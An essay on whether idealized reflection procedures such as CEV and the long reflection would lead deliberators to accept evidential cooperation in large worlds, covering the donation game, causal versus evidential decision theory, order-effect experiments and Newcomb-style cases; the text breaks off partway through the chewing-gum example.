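# Whether idealized deliberators would converge on evidential cooperation in large worlds

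## The proposal and what it would mean to converge on it

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory about how to act in a universe with very many civilizations that can never affect one another. Under ECL, an agent in such a universe should give some weight to the values of distant agents who make decisions much as it does, because its choice to help them is evidence that they are choosing to help it. Oesterheld (2017) put the idea forward as "multiverse-wide superrationality" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. ECL is the newer name, according to CLR's *Overview*, the reading list of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where part of the work took place.

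An idealized deliberator is a person, group or artificial system that reflects with far more time, information and care than anyone has now. Such deliberators might start from different values and beliefs and follow different rules for reflecting. The question is whether they would all come to accept evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and act on it. Answering it requires a precise version of the argument for ECL and a precise definition of agreement, since two deliberators could agree about the argument and still act quite differently.

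### The donation game

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who introduced the term "superrationality" in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while replying D gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and they all know that the organizer picked people who think alike about odd problems like this one.

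| Your reply | The other 19 reply | You receive |
|---|---|---|
| C | all C | 19 × $2 = $38 |
| D | all D | $5 |
| D | all C | $38 + $5 = $43 |
| C | all D | $0 |

If k of the other players cooperate, a player gets 2k dollars by choosing C and 2k + 5 by choosing D, so D leaves her $5 better off whatever the others do. Standard game theory therefore favours D. But if all twenty players choose D, each gets $5, instead of the $38 each would have got if all had chosen C.

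Hofstadter's solution is easiest to understand with exact copies. Suppose the other 19 players are atom-by-atom duplicates of you, in identical circumstances, and that their brains work deterministically. Then you cannot defect while they cooperate, or the reverse. This rules out the $43 and $0 payoffs, leaving a choice between $38 and $5. Small differences, such as a forgotten childhood memory or a letter in a different typeface, hardly matter if they don't affect the reasoning that determines the reply. A player who concludes C should then expect most of the others to conclude C too. Hofstadter compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

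A player might try to do better by deciding that the rational policy is for everyone except her to cooperate. Oesterheld replies that every other player has the same reason to make an exception for themselves, because they also want more money. If that reason leads her to defect, she should expect the others to defect too.

Oesterheld distinguishes two grounds for expecting matching replies. The first is similarity, meaning that the players happen to think in similar ways. The second is common rationality, meaning that the players are all rational and will therefore all find the problem's one rational answer. He prefers to argue from similarity, partly because no authority can certify that distant civilizations are rational. Similarity is also a better starting point for arguing that idealized deliberators would converge on ECL. Common rationality assumes that good reasoners arrive at the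 same answer, which is much of what that argument has to prove.

### Causes, evidence and correlation

Whether C is the right reply depends on what can count as a reason for an act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only an act's effects count. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the best act is the one with the highest expected value given that one performs it, so what the act is evidence of also counts.

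Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different replies in the donation game. Let p be the probability that any given other player replies C. A causal decision theorist holds p fixed when she compares her options, because what she writes on her card can't change what anyone else writes. C then has an expected payoff of 38p dollars and D has one of 38p + 5, so D is better at every value of p. An evidential decision theorist uses two probabilities: the chance that another player cooperates given that she does, and the chance that another player cooperates given that she defects. If r is the first probability minus the second, C is better when 38r is greater than 5, or when r is above roughly 0.13.

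This r is the evidential correlation, or how much one's own choice changes the probability one assigns to another agent making the matching choice. It is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for a stranger about whom one's own choice provides no evidence. In the donation game, a shift of 14 percentage points in the probability for each of the other players is enough to support C, so the players need not be close to copies.

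"Correlation" here concerns what a deliberator should believe about similar agents, conditional on her own choice, before she knows how her reasoning will come out. It need not appear as a pattern in past cases. As Oesterheld points out, two similar agents who always made the same decision would show no correlation in the resulting data, since neither choice ever varied. Someone who types 507 ÷ 13 into one calculator and reads 39 becomes sure that an identical calculator in the next room would display the same answer, though she has changed nothing in that room. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of answers to common objections, quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed making a similar point, that EDT uses conditional credences and observed frequencies matter only so far as they inform those credences. So r depends on what the deliberator already knows, which is why updatelessness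 (choosing the policy one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's present information) will matter later.

EDT gives ECL its name, but other decision theories can also support it. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to CDT, is based on logical connections between agents' choices, and its proponents also want to cooperate with near-copies. ECL is harder to justify under CDT. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) argues that causal decision theorists will not cooperate with agents they cannot affect, and that it would be foolish for anyone to cooperate with them then, because they would not return the favour. Two evidential decision makers could cooperate if they thought it likely that they would reach the same decision.

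### From twenty players to a large world

On Earth this reasoning seldom matters much, because people usually know a good deal about how others will behave, and their own choices add little to that knowledge. Oesterheld also assumes a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse with very many civilizations that can never interact. Some of their inhabitants presumably think about such problems the way some people here do. They have different values, but can sometimes promote one another's values while sacrificing little of their own. Like the players with their letters, none of them can influence what the others decide.

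His example is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can do slightly more for her own cause, which is worth 1 to her and to others who share her aim, or she can create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, an agent who cares about art and interestingness faces the reverse choice. Her region already holds most of the interesting things it could, but also a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help is evidence that the art lover helps too. When both help, each does better by her own values than if both had stuck to their own causes.

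The two deliberators do not interact. ECL differs from acausal trade, in which each party works out or simulates the other's decision procedure and makes its help conditional on the result. In ECL, a deliberator's own decision serves as her prediction of what the other will do, according to CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an early plain-language account. The help she gets also need not come from those she helped. She helps the values she is best placed to help, and expects that those best placed to help hers are reasoning the same way.

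Unlike the game with the letters, ECL gives a player reason to cooperate only if she cares about what happens in places she will never see. A player who cares only about her bank balance has good reason to play the donation game but none to practise ECL, because nobody in another galaxy can pay into her account. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden uses the term "universe-wide values" for values on which a large enough impact outside one's light cone (the region one can causally affect), if one could have it, would dominate the value of one's options.

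Oesterheld also uses the size of the world to answer the worry that real correlations are weak. Suppose that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question, but that a billion others remain. If our cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators. The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the benefits. Each player in the donation game has a separate bank account, whereas someone trying to reduce suffering in a large world shares that goal with many others. If she helps other causes instead, that is evidence that they do so too, and her cause loses their efforts as well as hers. This loss grows with the number of agents who share her goal.

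### The cooperation condition

Take two value systems, and a deliberator who holds one of them. She can promote her own values or help the other side's. Judged by her own values, helping pays when

n_other × r_other × b > (1 + n_same × r_same) × c

Here c is the loss to her values when someone who shares them helps the other side instead, and b is the gain to her values from each helper who holds other values. The two n's count the distant agents who hold other values and those who share hers, and the two r's are her evidential correlations with an agent of each kind. The left side is the number of additional helpers she should expect from the other side if she helps, multiplied by b. On the right, the 1 stands for the deliberator herself, and n_same × r_same is the number of like-minded agents whose effort she should expect to lose if she helps.

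Suppose b is 10 and c is 1, with a billion distant agents of each kind. Let r_same be 0.5 and r_other 0.2, so she correlates more closely with agents who share her values. The gain from helping is a billion × 0.2 × 10, or 2 billion. The loss is 1 + (a billion × 0.5 × 1), or about 0.5 billion. The gain is about four times the loss, so she should help.

The sizes of the correlations matter much less here than their ratio. If both were a thousand times weaker, the gain would be 2 million and the cost 500,001, so helping would still be worthwhile. But if r_same stayed at 0.5 and r_other fell to 0.05, the gain would be 500 million and the cost 500,000,001, so helping would no longer be worthwhile. With equal numbers on both sides and large populations, helping is worthwhile when b/c is greater than r_same/r_other. DiGiovanni's objection in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not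 be action-guiding* (2025) concerns this ratio. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. If they are more than ten times as correlated, helping is not worthwhile in the worked case.

A causal decision theorist treats both correlations as irrelevant. Without them, the condition becomes 0 > c, which is false whenever helping requires any sacrifice.

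The condition is a simplification for this discussion. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a fuller treatment with any number of "types" of agent, each a combination of values and circumstances. In his model, a compromise benefits a type when the type gains at least as much from other types' cooperation as it loses from its own members' compromising. He weights each side by the probability that another agent belongs to the relevant type. When there are many agents, what an agent does for itself in its own region becomes negligible, just as the 1 does above. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether others reason similarly. The simplified condition keeps numbers and correlations separate because reflection might change a deliberator's view of one but not the other.

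Oesterheld's own example calculation is simpler still. He imagines n perfectly correlated agents, all with different values, each choosing between a benefit to itself and a benefit to each of k others picked at random. Helping is better when k times the benefit to one recipient exceeds the benefit to oneself. The calculation has no counterpart to n_same, which is one reason he reaches the strong conclusion that an agent should count its own values no more heavily than anyone else's. It also shows that when helpers divide their efforts among many causes, b should be read as the average benefit to one's own cause, counting helpers who do nothing for it.

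Several assumptions stand behind the condition:

- Value adds up across regions, so that help is worth the same whatever happens elsewhere. Total utilitarians, who care about the sum of well-being, satisfy this. Treutlein notes that those who care about average well-being across the multiverse do not. Nor does someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and has no use for a second one.
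- There are only two value systems, and neither gains or loses when the other's holders pursue their own aims.
- Everyone chooses between the same two options, and b, c and the correlations are uniform within each group. Real agents have many options, and none of them bears the label "cooperate".
- Helpers know enough about distant values to do some good, and b already allows for their mistakes.
- The numbers are finite and the correlations are not negative.

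The deliberator measures both b and c by her own values, so the condition does not require comparing one agent's utility with another's. Later sections vary one term at a time. Her decision theory determines whether the r's count at all, and what she learns can shrink them. The n's depend on cosmology. Her values and the terms of the compromise determine b and c.

### Agreeing on the argument, the terms and the conduct

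Deliberators could converge on ECL by all accepting its argument that correlation with distant agents is a reason to help them, and that one should help whenever the condition holds. They could also all reject the argument, which would be convergence too, but against ECL. Accepting the argument does not commit anyone to helping. Two deliberators might accept it but disagree about r_other, or agree about every fact and still reach different verdicts because the numbers depend on each deliberator's position.

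Suppose nine billion agents hold one set of values and one billion hold the other, with everything else as in the worked case. For a member of the majority, helping brings a gain of 2 billion and a loss of 4.5 billion, so she should decline. For a member of the minority, it brings a gain of 18 billion and a loss of half a billion, so helping seems well worth it. But she can also follow the majority's reasoning. Once she expects the majority to decline whatever she does, her r_other drops towards zero and she loses her reason to help, so nobody helps even though both sides have accepted the argument.

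Different terms would leave the majority better off. If each of its members gave up 0.4 to provide help worth 4, the majority would lose only 1.8 billion and gain 2 billion, while the minority would still gain 7.2 billion and lose half a billion. So deliberators also need to converge on the terms of compromise, which agreement about decision theory does not settle. In Treutlein's model, reaching an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off requires all cooperators to maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. How they could find the same weights is a separate problem. *Anthropic decision theory* describes a mystical brand X that compels each bearer to cooperate with every other bearer, but not with bearers of an otherwise identical brand Y. Two schools of deliberators who accepted ECL with different weights could end up in a similar position.

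Finally, deliberators might act alike, which has to mean following the same policy rather than doing the same things. Under a shared policy, each would do what the other does if they changed places. Agents who maximize the same weighted sum in different regions will do different things because their opportunities differ, and on the CLR account each should work where its comparative advantage lies.

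Deliberators can also act similarly without agreeing on the argument. The CLR account suggests that a minimal version of ECL amounts to all-out ordinary cooperation with the value systems we know on Earth, and a causal decision theorist who simply cares about other people's aims might already live that way. A convinced evidentialist would act the same way, but could not take her own choice as evidence of what the causal decision theorist does. Oesterheld's rule is that acting solely for a given reason provides no evidence about agents who do not know or care about that reason. An agent moved by kindness alone would have helped anyway, so its help adds nothing to r_other.

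## How reflection procedures differ and why their results might too

A reflection procedure idealizes deliberation by specifying who deliberates, what information and help they receive, how they settle disagreements and when they stop. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several, usually to define what a person should value or what a powerful AI should aim for. These procedures differ in ways that could determine whether the deliberators end up practising ECL.

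### The main proposals

The simplest procedure idealizes one person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith holds that what you have reason to do is what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances. That version of you has no false beliefs and every relevant true one. It deliberates alone, so it only has to resolve conflicts among its own desires, and it is finished once they are as coherent as possible.

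Other philosophers doubted that such an adviser is possible, or that she would have any authority. David Sobel pointed out in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that she has to compare the lives she might lead, including what each is like from the inside, and that living through one may change how she responds to the next. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone able to take up all these perspectives may differ too much from the original person to settle what is good for them. David Enoch questioned in *Why Idealize?* (2005) the reason for consulting an improved self at all. We trust an ideal judge of the time because her verdict tracks what time it is. But if the adviser's preferences make something valuable, there is no independent value for them to track, so this reason for idealizing doesn't apply.

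Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) idealizes the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the first task for a superintelligent AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. CEV extends this reasoning to much harder questions by having the AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

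The AI also estimates how far it can rely on these predictions. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a prediction to the person as they are now. Wishes count for more when they are widely shared, strongly held and not muddled, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference of 60%. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Even a successful result need not be final, since humanity might turn out to want a different procedure.

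In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) returned to idealizing a single person. He imagined giving her an extremely powerful computer, and defined the AI's goal as whatever goal she would eventually write down. Nobody could run this process in full, so the AI would have to act on its best guess about her answer. She would decide how to reach that answer, and Christiano wanted her to have enough time for her views to settle. He did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

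The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described a "long reflection" that would be an actual period of history with no fixed end date. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other irreversible disasters, and then work out what kind of future would be best. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord hopes that people would find the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise the answer on which an ideal process would converge. If some disagreements remained, people should look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

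### Choices that could change the verdict on ECL

These procedures could give different verdicts on ECL even if everyone reasoned well, partly because they differ in who takes part. A sole deliberator who does not care about distant places will finish without practising ECL. A procedure that starts with all of humanity will include people who do care, and the result will depend on how much weight they get. Yudkowsky prefers to start with everyone, partly because a collective procedure can later decide to give each person a separate outcome, while separate individual procedures could not rewrite the rules for how they interact.

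The outcome of reflection may depend as much on what the deliberators encounter, and in what order, as on who they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would think she had learned a better way to live. A deliberator with full information will have read the novel, so an altruist who began with good reasons to practise ECL could finish with none.

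The same could happen with decision theory. Someone who begins with the donation game among near-copies may conclude that correlation is a reason to act, and then try to explain away the cases that seem to count against EDT. In one of these, smoking does not cause cancer but is a sign of a condition that does, and EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Someone who begins with the smoking case may adopt CDT instead, and then come to accept defecting against her own near-copies.

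A group of deliberators also needs a rule for combining their views. Suppose three deliberators agree that helping distant agents is worthwhile only if correlation is a reason to act, the correlations are favourable and the world is large enough, but they disagree about which of these conditions hold.

| Deliberator | Correlation is a reason to act | The correlations are favourable | The world is large enough | Helping is worthwhile |
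|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose three deliberators each reject a different premise of the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and the other two accept it. If they vote on each premise and accept what follows, they will practise ECL, because every premise wins by two votes to one. If they vote directly on the conclusion, they will unanimously reject it. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. More information might remove it by leading the three to agree about the premises, but if they still disagree when they stop deliberating, the outcome depends on the voting rule. A rule that tries to reconcile their views, as Ord's does, might lead them to devote some of their resources to ECL, even though none of them thinks that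 worthwhile.

The stopping rule matters if opinions go back and forth. Deliberators who stop early might still be persuaded by the analogy with copies, before anyone has noticed that correlation with like-minded agents makes helping a greater sacrifice. They might have changed their minds a century later, and changed them back a century after that. Carlsmith points out that some people would choose to fix certain beliefs early and never become fully informed. In CEV, the AI would shut down if wishes remained too chaotic, leaving no verdict on ECL.

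Procedures also differ in how much weight they give to conclusions that seem strange to people now. In CEV, the AI should be much quicker to accept a warning from humanity's distant future selves than a positive instruction. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that these selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but might not justify encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake.

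ECL might well require something equally baffling, such as devoting part of a galaxy to an alien art form. An AI following Yudkowsky's rule might then refuse to act on ECL, even if it predicted that most people would eventually accept the argument. It might still avoid destroying things that distant agents value. The cheesecake comparison is not exact, though, because people can already follow the argument for ECL, even if they could not understand the art. Yudkowsky says he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason to do it.

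Yudkowsky also had second thoughts about requiring compromise in the procedure from the start. If people have to compromise on everything, including whether to drop the requirement, they may never get rid of it. The LessWrong Wiki's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

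### Whether any procedure is privileged

Differences between procedures matter more if none of them is clearly the right one to use, and Carlsmith argues that none is. He criticizes "idealizing subjectivism", the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, and that it is valuable for you because that version values it.

He begins with a robot whose program contains an explicit goal, to maximize paperclips. One can make the robot more intelligent and check that it still has the same goal. Humans have no such explicit goal to check, only a jumble of desires, habits and principles that idealization is meant to make coherent. So one can't test a procedure by checking whether it preserves a person's true values, because on this view her true values are whatever the right procedure produces.

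Requiring full information is not enough to pick out the right procedure on neutral grounds. Full information does not determine how a person should choose between two things she wants for their own sake, or how much weight she should give a moral theory's simplicity against her intuitions. Learning the same facts in a different order might also leave her with different values. And a being with full information could be very unlike the person it started from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and cannot explain why to the original Carlsmith. It is hard to say whether this being has understood something important or gone wrong.

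Another approach is to use whatever procedure the person herself favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as about anything else. She may also change her mind about her favourite procedure when she sees that it would lead her to give up something she cherishes, and it seems wrong to rule out that she had been mistaken to favour it.

Asking which procedure her idealized self would favour is circular, since one needs a procedure to find out. Requiring only that the person who comes out of a procedure endorse it is too weak a test, because someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards. Similarly, deliberators who end up accepting ECL and those who end up rejecting it may all approve of the process that led them there.

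Carlsmith finds that adding safeguards does not help either. Ten copies of him could think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of thought. But he can always ask why the process should not use a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any stopping point seems to leave room for mistakes that a longer process would have caught.

Carlsmith's argument applies to some parts of ECL more than others. How many civilizations exist is a factual question whose answer does not depend on how anyone reflects, so a procedure that gets it wrong is worse for that reason. Decision theory is less straightforward, because a causalist and an evidentialist can agree on every fact about the donation game, including how much money each kind of player tends to make, and still disagree about which reply is rational. Carlsmith doubts that any normative facts,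 including facts about which decision theory is rational, exist over and above the natural ones.

The best reply is suggested by Smith's view that reasons are the same for everyone, and that fully rational people would therefore converge in what they want. If there is a correct decision theory and careful thinkers can recognize it, their starting points should not matter much. They could correct early mistakes, as people do in arithmetic, where different methods lead to the same answer. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this. He thought that if some chain of moral reasoning would persuade any human who listened with an open mind, CEV would find it, though he did not expect that to happen.

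This reply requires both that a correct answer exists and that the procedures are sensitive to it, since a truth that nobody can detect will not lead deliberators to agree. Agreement also would not prove that they had found the truth. Carlsmith raises the possibility that some corrupting idea would take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they took. His idealized selves would then all agree, but their agreement would be no reason to trust them.

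A more modest reply is that complete agreement is unnecessary. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his possible idealized selves will want to spend their lives eating bricks, even if they disagree about a great deal else, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake for him without knowing which of them to trust. ECL is a harder case because people who have studied it closely already disagree. Oesterheld thinks it has large practical implications, while DiGiovanni doubts that it can guide action. Carlsmith guesses that agents across the multiverse would disagree about a lot, and that individual deliberators' conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started, though he treats this as an empirical question.

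### Order effects among philosophers

Nobody can observe an idealized deliberator, but psychologists can test whether expertise and reflection make people less sensitive to the order in which they consider things. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in varying orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. Some were versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. People tend to object more to pushing someone in front of a trolley than to diverting the trolley towards him.

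The order affected the judgments of all three groups, and it affected the philosophers about as much as the others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general moral principles after the scenarios, and the order of the cases substantially affected which ones the philosophers endorsed. This result matters most for reflection procedures because if an accident of ordering can affect which principle someone accepts, and she then uses that principle to judge further cases, the effect could grow as she reflects.

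In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same two researchers tested some remedies. They used the trolley problem again, along with a problem whose outcomes can be described as either lives saved or lives lost. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had a stable opinion beforehand, or among those who claimed expertise on those issues.

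These experiments are good evidence that philosophical training is not enough to make people's conclusions independent of the order in which they reached them. They are much weaker evidence about idealized deliberators. The participants had a short wait, whereas an idealized deliberator could have centuries, and they answered alone, without seeing the answers of people given the opposite order. An idealized deliberator could know about order effects and consider the arguments in every order. She could also have copies of herself follow different paths of reflection and compare their conclusions. The experiments also concerned moral dilemmas, so they do not show how large the effects would be for decision theory.

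Comparing their reasoning would help the copies most if they could identify a mistake that one of them had made. If they found none and still disagreed, they would need a rule for combining their conclusions, and Carlsmith's doubts about privileged procedures would apply to that rule too. So the experiments do not settle whether ideal reflection depends on order, but they give anyone who claims that it does not something to explain.

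### Leaving the question to later reflection

If all careful deliberators would reach the same verdict on ECL, people today could leave the matter to wiser successors. Oesterheld considers a version of this choice for AI, between giving it a goal that already includes the values of distant cooperators and letting it work out the compromise for itself. He sees several advantages in the second option. If ECL turns out not to work, an AI built to care about extraterrestrials' values would be much worse than one that had only our own. An AI that worked out the compromise for itself could also correct our mistakes about the terms, and stop spending resources on distant agents if it discovered that there were none.

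But the AI would still have to reason in accordance with the right decision theory. Oesterheld thinks the way an AI makes decisions may follow from choices about its architecture rather than from a decision theory written explicitly into the program, so he wants researchers to find out which design choices lead to which decision theories. He also mentions other ways an AI might fail to arrive at ECL, such as being unable to infer the existence of places it can't observe, or not caring about them. Christiano is more relaxed in *Indirect decision theory*, where he sees some reason to study decision theory today but is not convinced that people can't delegate it to an AI.

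Nguyen and Aldred, who have written an introduction to ECL and replies to common objections, argue that if we wait, we might lose the chance to practise it. People might build an AI that does not share their goals. The people in charge of an obedient AI might not want it to consider ECL. Or an AI might have the right values but make serious errors when thinking about such unfamiliar questions. They add that we may have to make some commitments early, because our evidential influence on others might decline over time. They say their case for acting now is most plausible if views on decision theory are not convergent, meaning that the conclusions later people and AIs reach about ECL could depend on what we do this decade.

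Wei Dai replied by asking what anyone could do to make future AIs more likely to practise ECL. He doubted the obvious approach, which is to give them a decision theory that supports it. Decision theory has so many open problems, and progress is so slow, that he thought people were unlikely to solve it well enough in time. He would not be comfortable letting an AI use a human-specified theory for decisions as consequential as whether and how to practise ECL. He preferred to make sure that AIs are philosophically competent and then let them solve decision theory before they make such decisions. Nguyen agreed with much of this. She said she was not fully committed to the agenda partly because she lacked exciting ideas for what to do, though she attributed some of that lack to her own limited technical expertise.

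Dai's suggestion avoids choosing a decision theory now, but the designers would still have to decide what counts as philosophical competence. If all competent reasoners converge, it matters little which one the designers build, but otherwise the designers may unknowingly settle the question of ECL. Yudkowsky similarly said of CEV that handing decisions over to humanity is itself a decision, and that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to the same stable result or to different ones.

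Carlsmith accepts a cautious form of delegation despite his doubts about ideal procedures. People could make a small improvement that they have good reason to trust, such as removing the threat of extinction, and let their improved selves choose the next one. No one has to specify the whole procedure in advance. But even small steps involve value judgments, and in a group an early step can change who has the power to choose later ones.

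## Whether reflection would settle on a decision theory that supports cooperation

Philosophers have disagreed about causal and evidential decision theory for more than fifty years. If idealized deliberators also disagreed, some would treat their correlation with distant agents as a reason to help them and others would not, even if they all had the same values and the same beliefs about what the universe is like.

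### How each theory treats the correlations

Followers of both theories weigh the value of each possible world by a probability, but they use different probabilities. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* sets the two formulas side by side. With V(W) for the value of a world and A for an act, they amount to this:

- EDT: the value of A is the sum, over all worlds W, of V(W) × P(W, given that one does A).
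- CDT: the value of A is the sum, over all worlds W, of V(W) × P(if one did A, W would result).

If a deliberator helps promote a distant civilization's values, her choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. Under EDT, r_other and r_same therefore take whatever values her conditional probabilities imply. Under CDT, both are zero because her choice has no effect on what the distant agents do.

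Functional decision theory (FDT) has the deliberator ask what would happen if her decision procedure produced one answer rather than another. Anyone else running the same procedure would produce the same answer, just as an identical calculator would display the same number. Under FDT, only this logical dependence and ordinary causal effects matter. Updateless decision theory also uses logical dependence, and adds updatelessness.

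FDT and EDT can therefore disagree about ECL. In the worked case, r_same was 0.5 and r_other was 0.2, and helping was well worth it. Suppose some of this correlation exists because similar histories made both civilizations generous, and the rest comes from shared reasoning. Without the part due to history, r_same might fall to 0.4 and r_other to 0.03. The gain from helping would then be 300 million and the loss about 400 million, so a follower of FDT should decline to help, while an evidentialist should still help. These figures are invented, and the two theories would agree under some other figures.

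Oesterheld lists more than half a dozen alternatives to causal decision theory (CDT) and says that superrationality works in most of them. This claim is plausible for the donation game among near-copies, where shared reasoning accounts for almost all of the correlation. It is less obvious for distant agents with different values, so deliberators who all rejected CDT might still disagree about evidential cooperation in large worlds.

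### The case for causal decision theory

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A being that has correctly predicted hundreds of other people's choices put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone; otherwise it left the box empty. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick found two seemingly valid ways to reason about what to do.

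A causalist argues from dominance that you should take both boxes, because the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more. An evidentialist argues that you should take one box, because people who take one almost always find the million and people who take both almost never do.

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* gives a simpler case without the $1,000. You must take either the left box or the right box. Each contains $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 otherwise. Under EDT the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10, so an evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right. Under CDT the boxes are equally good, because switching would never change how much you got.

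Gallow thinks the left box appeals to people because they confuse control over what they believe with control over what is true. As you lean towards the left box, you get evidence that there is $100 in both, but you don't put it there. He suggests imagining a friend making the choice while you can see inside the boxes. Whether each box holds $100 or $10, a friend who pays $90 for the left one is wasting money.

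The same test counts against ECL. Suppose an observer can see both our region and a distant one, and already knows whether the agents there are helping us. Whether or not they are, we would lose c by helping them and gain nothing. She will therefore think that, by our own values, we would do better to keep our resources.

An evidentialist can reply that the observer has information the deliberator lacks. Anyone who could see the money, evidentialists included, would stop caring which box she took. The two sides disagree about what to do before seeing it, and nobody practising ECL will ever see what distant agents do. But it is still awkward that the evidentialist pays when she knows in advance that whatever she saw in the boxes would remove her reason for paying.

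Gallow also defends CDT in cases where the evidence comes from the future. In one such case, Santa has left a toy in one of two gifts, yours or your sister's, and coal in the other. You have a decorative sticker, and a reliable oracle tells you that whichever gift you put it on contains the toy. An evidentialist who wants the toy will put the sticker on her own gift. Gallow replies that the sticker can't change what Santa packed, so a causalist who cares only about who gets the toy has no reason to put it there. He concludes that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT, though it shows that causalists have to be careful about what they hold fixed when they ask what would have happened. Causalists already disagree about what to hold fixed, so CDT is itself a family of theories.

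### The case for its rivals

Many people who feel the force of dominance in Newcomb's problem feel it less when the predictor is replaced by another person like themselves. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two situations have the same structure. Two isolated prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other, with these payoffs for you:

| | The other stays silent | The other informs |
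|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You inform | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Like the transparent box, informing is worth an extra $1,000, whatever the other prisoner does. So a causalist informs even on an atom-by-atom duplicate of herself, knowing the duplicate will do the same and each will get $1,000 when each could have had $1 million.

EDT can recommend staying silent even when the prisoners are not duplicates. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* calculates that EDT recommends silence if the chance that both prisoners make the same choice is above 0.5005. That threshold is an evidential correlation of only 0.001 (0.5005 minus 0.4995). So with payoffs like these, very slight similarity is enough for an evidentialist and a causalist to act differently.

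Oesterheld regards cases like these as clear failures of CDT. They are also the natural starting point for ECL, because a deliberator who will not cooperate with her own duplicate for $1 million has no reason to cooperate with strangers in another galaxy. A causalist has to accept refusing to cooperate with her duplicate, and the reflection procedures that give most weight to intuitions about cases may well count this against her. She might reply that the example only seems to refute her because it is so hard to imagine duplicates choosing differently.

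### Chewing gum and knowing one's own reasons

The usual objection to EDT is that it treats mere symptoms as reasons. Oesterheld discusses it using an example of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that a gene called CGTA causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, while chewing gum itself gives some protection. The death rates are as follows:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
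| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers everyone's risk of death, from 99% to 89% for those with the gene and from 11% to 8% for those without. Suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and only 5% of non-chewers do. Then about 85% of chewers die (0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 8) and about 15% of non-chewers (0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 11). Someone who used those overall rates as her conditional probabilities would avoid gum because chewing is a sign of the gene. She would lose gum's protection without changing whether she has the gene.

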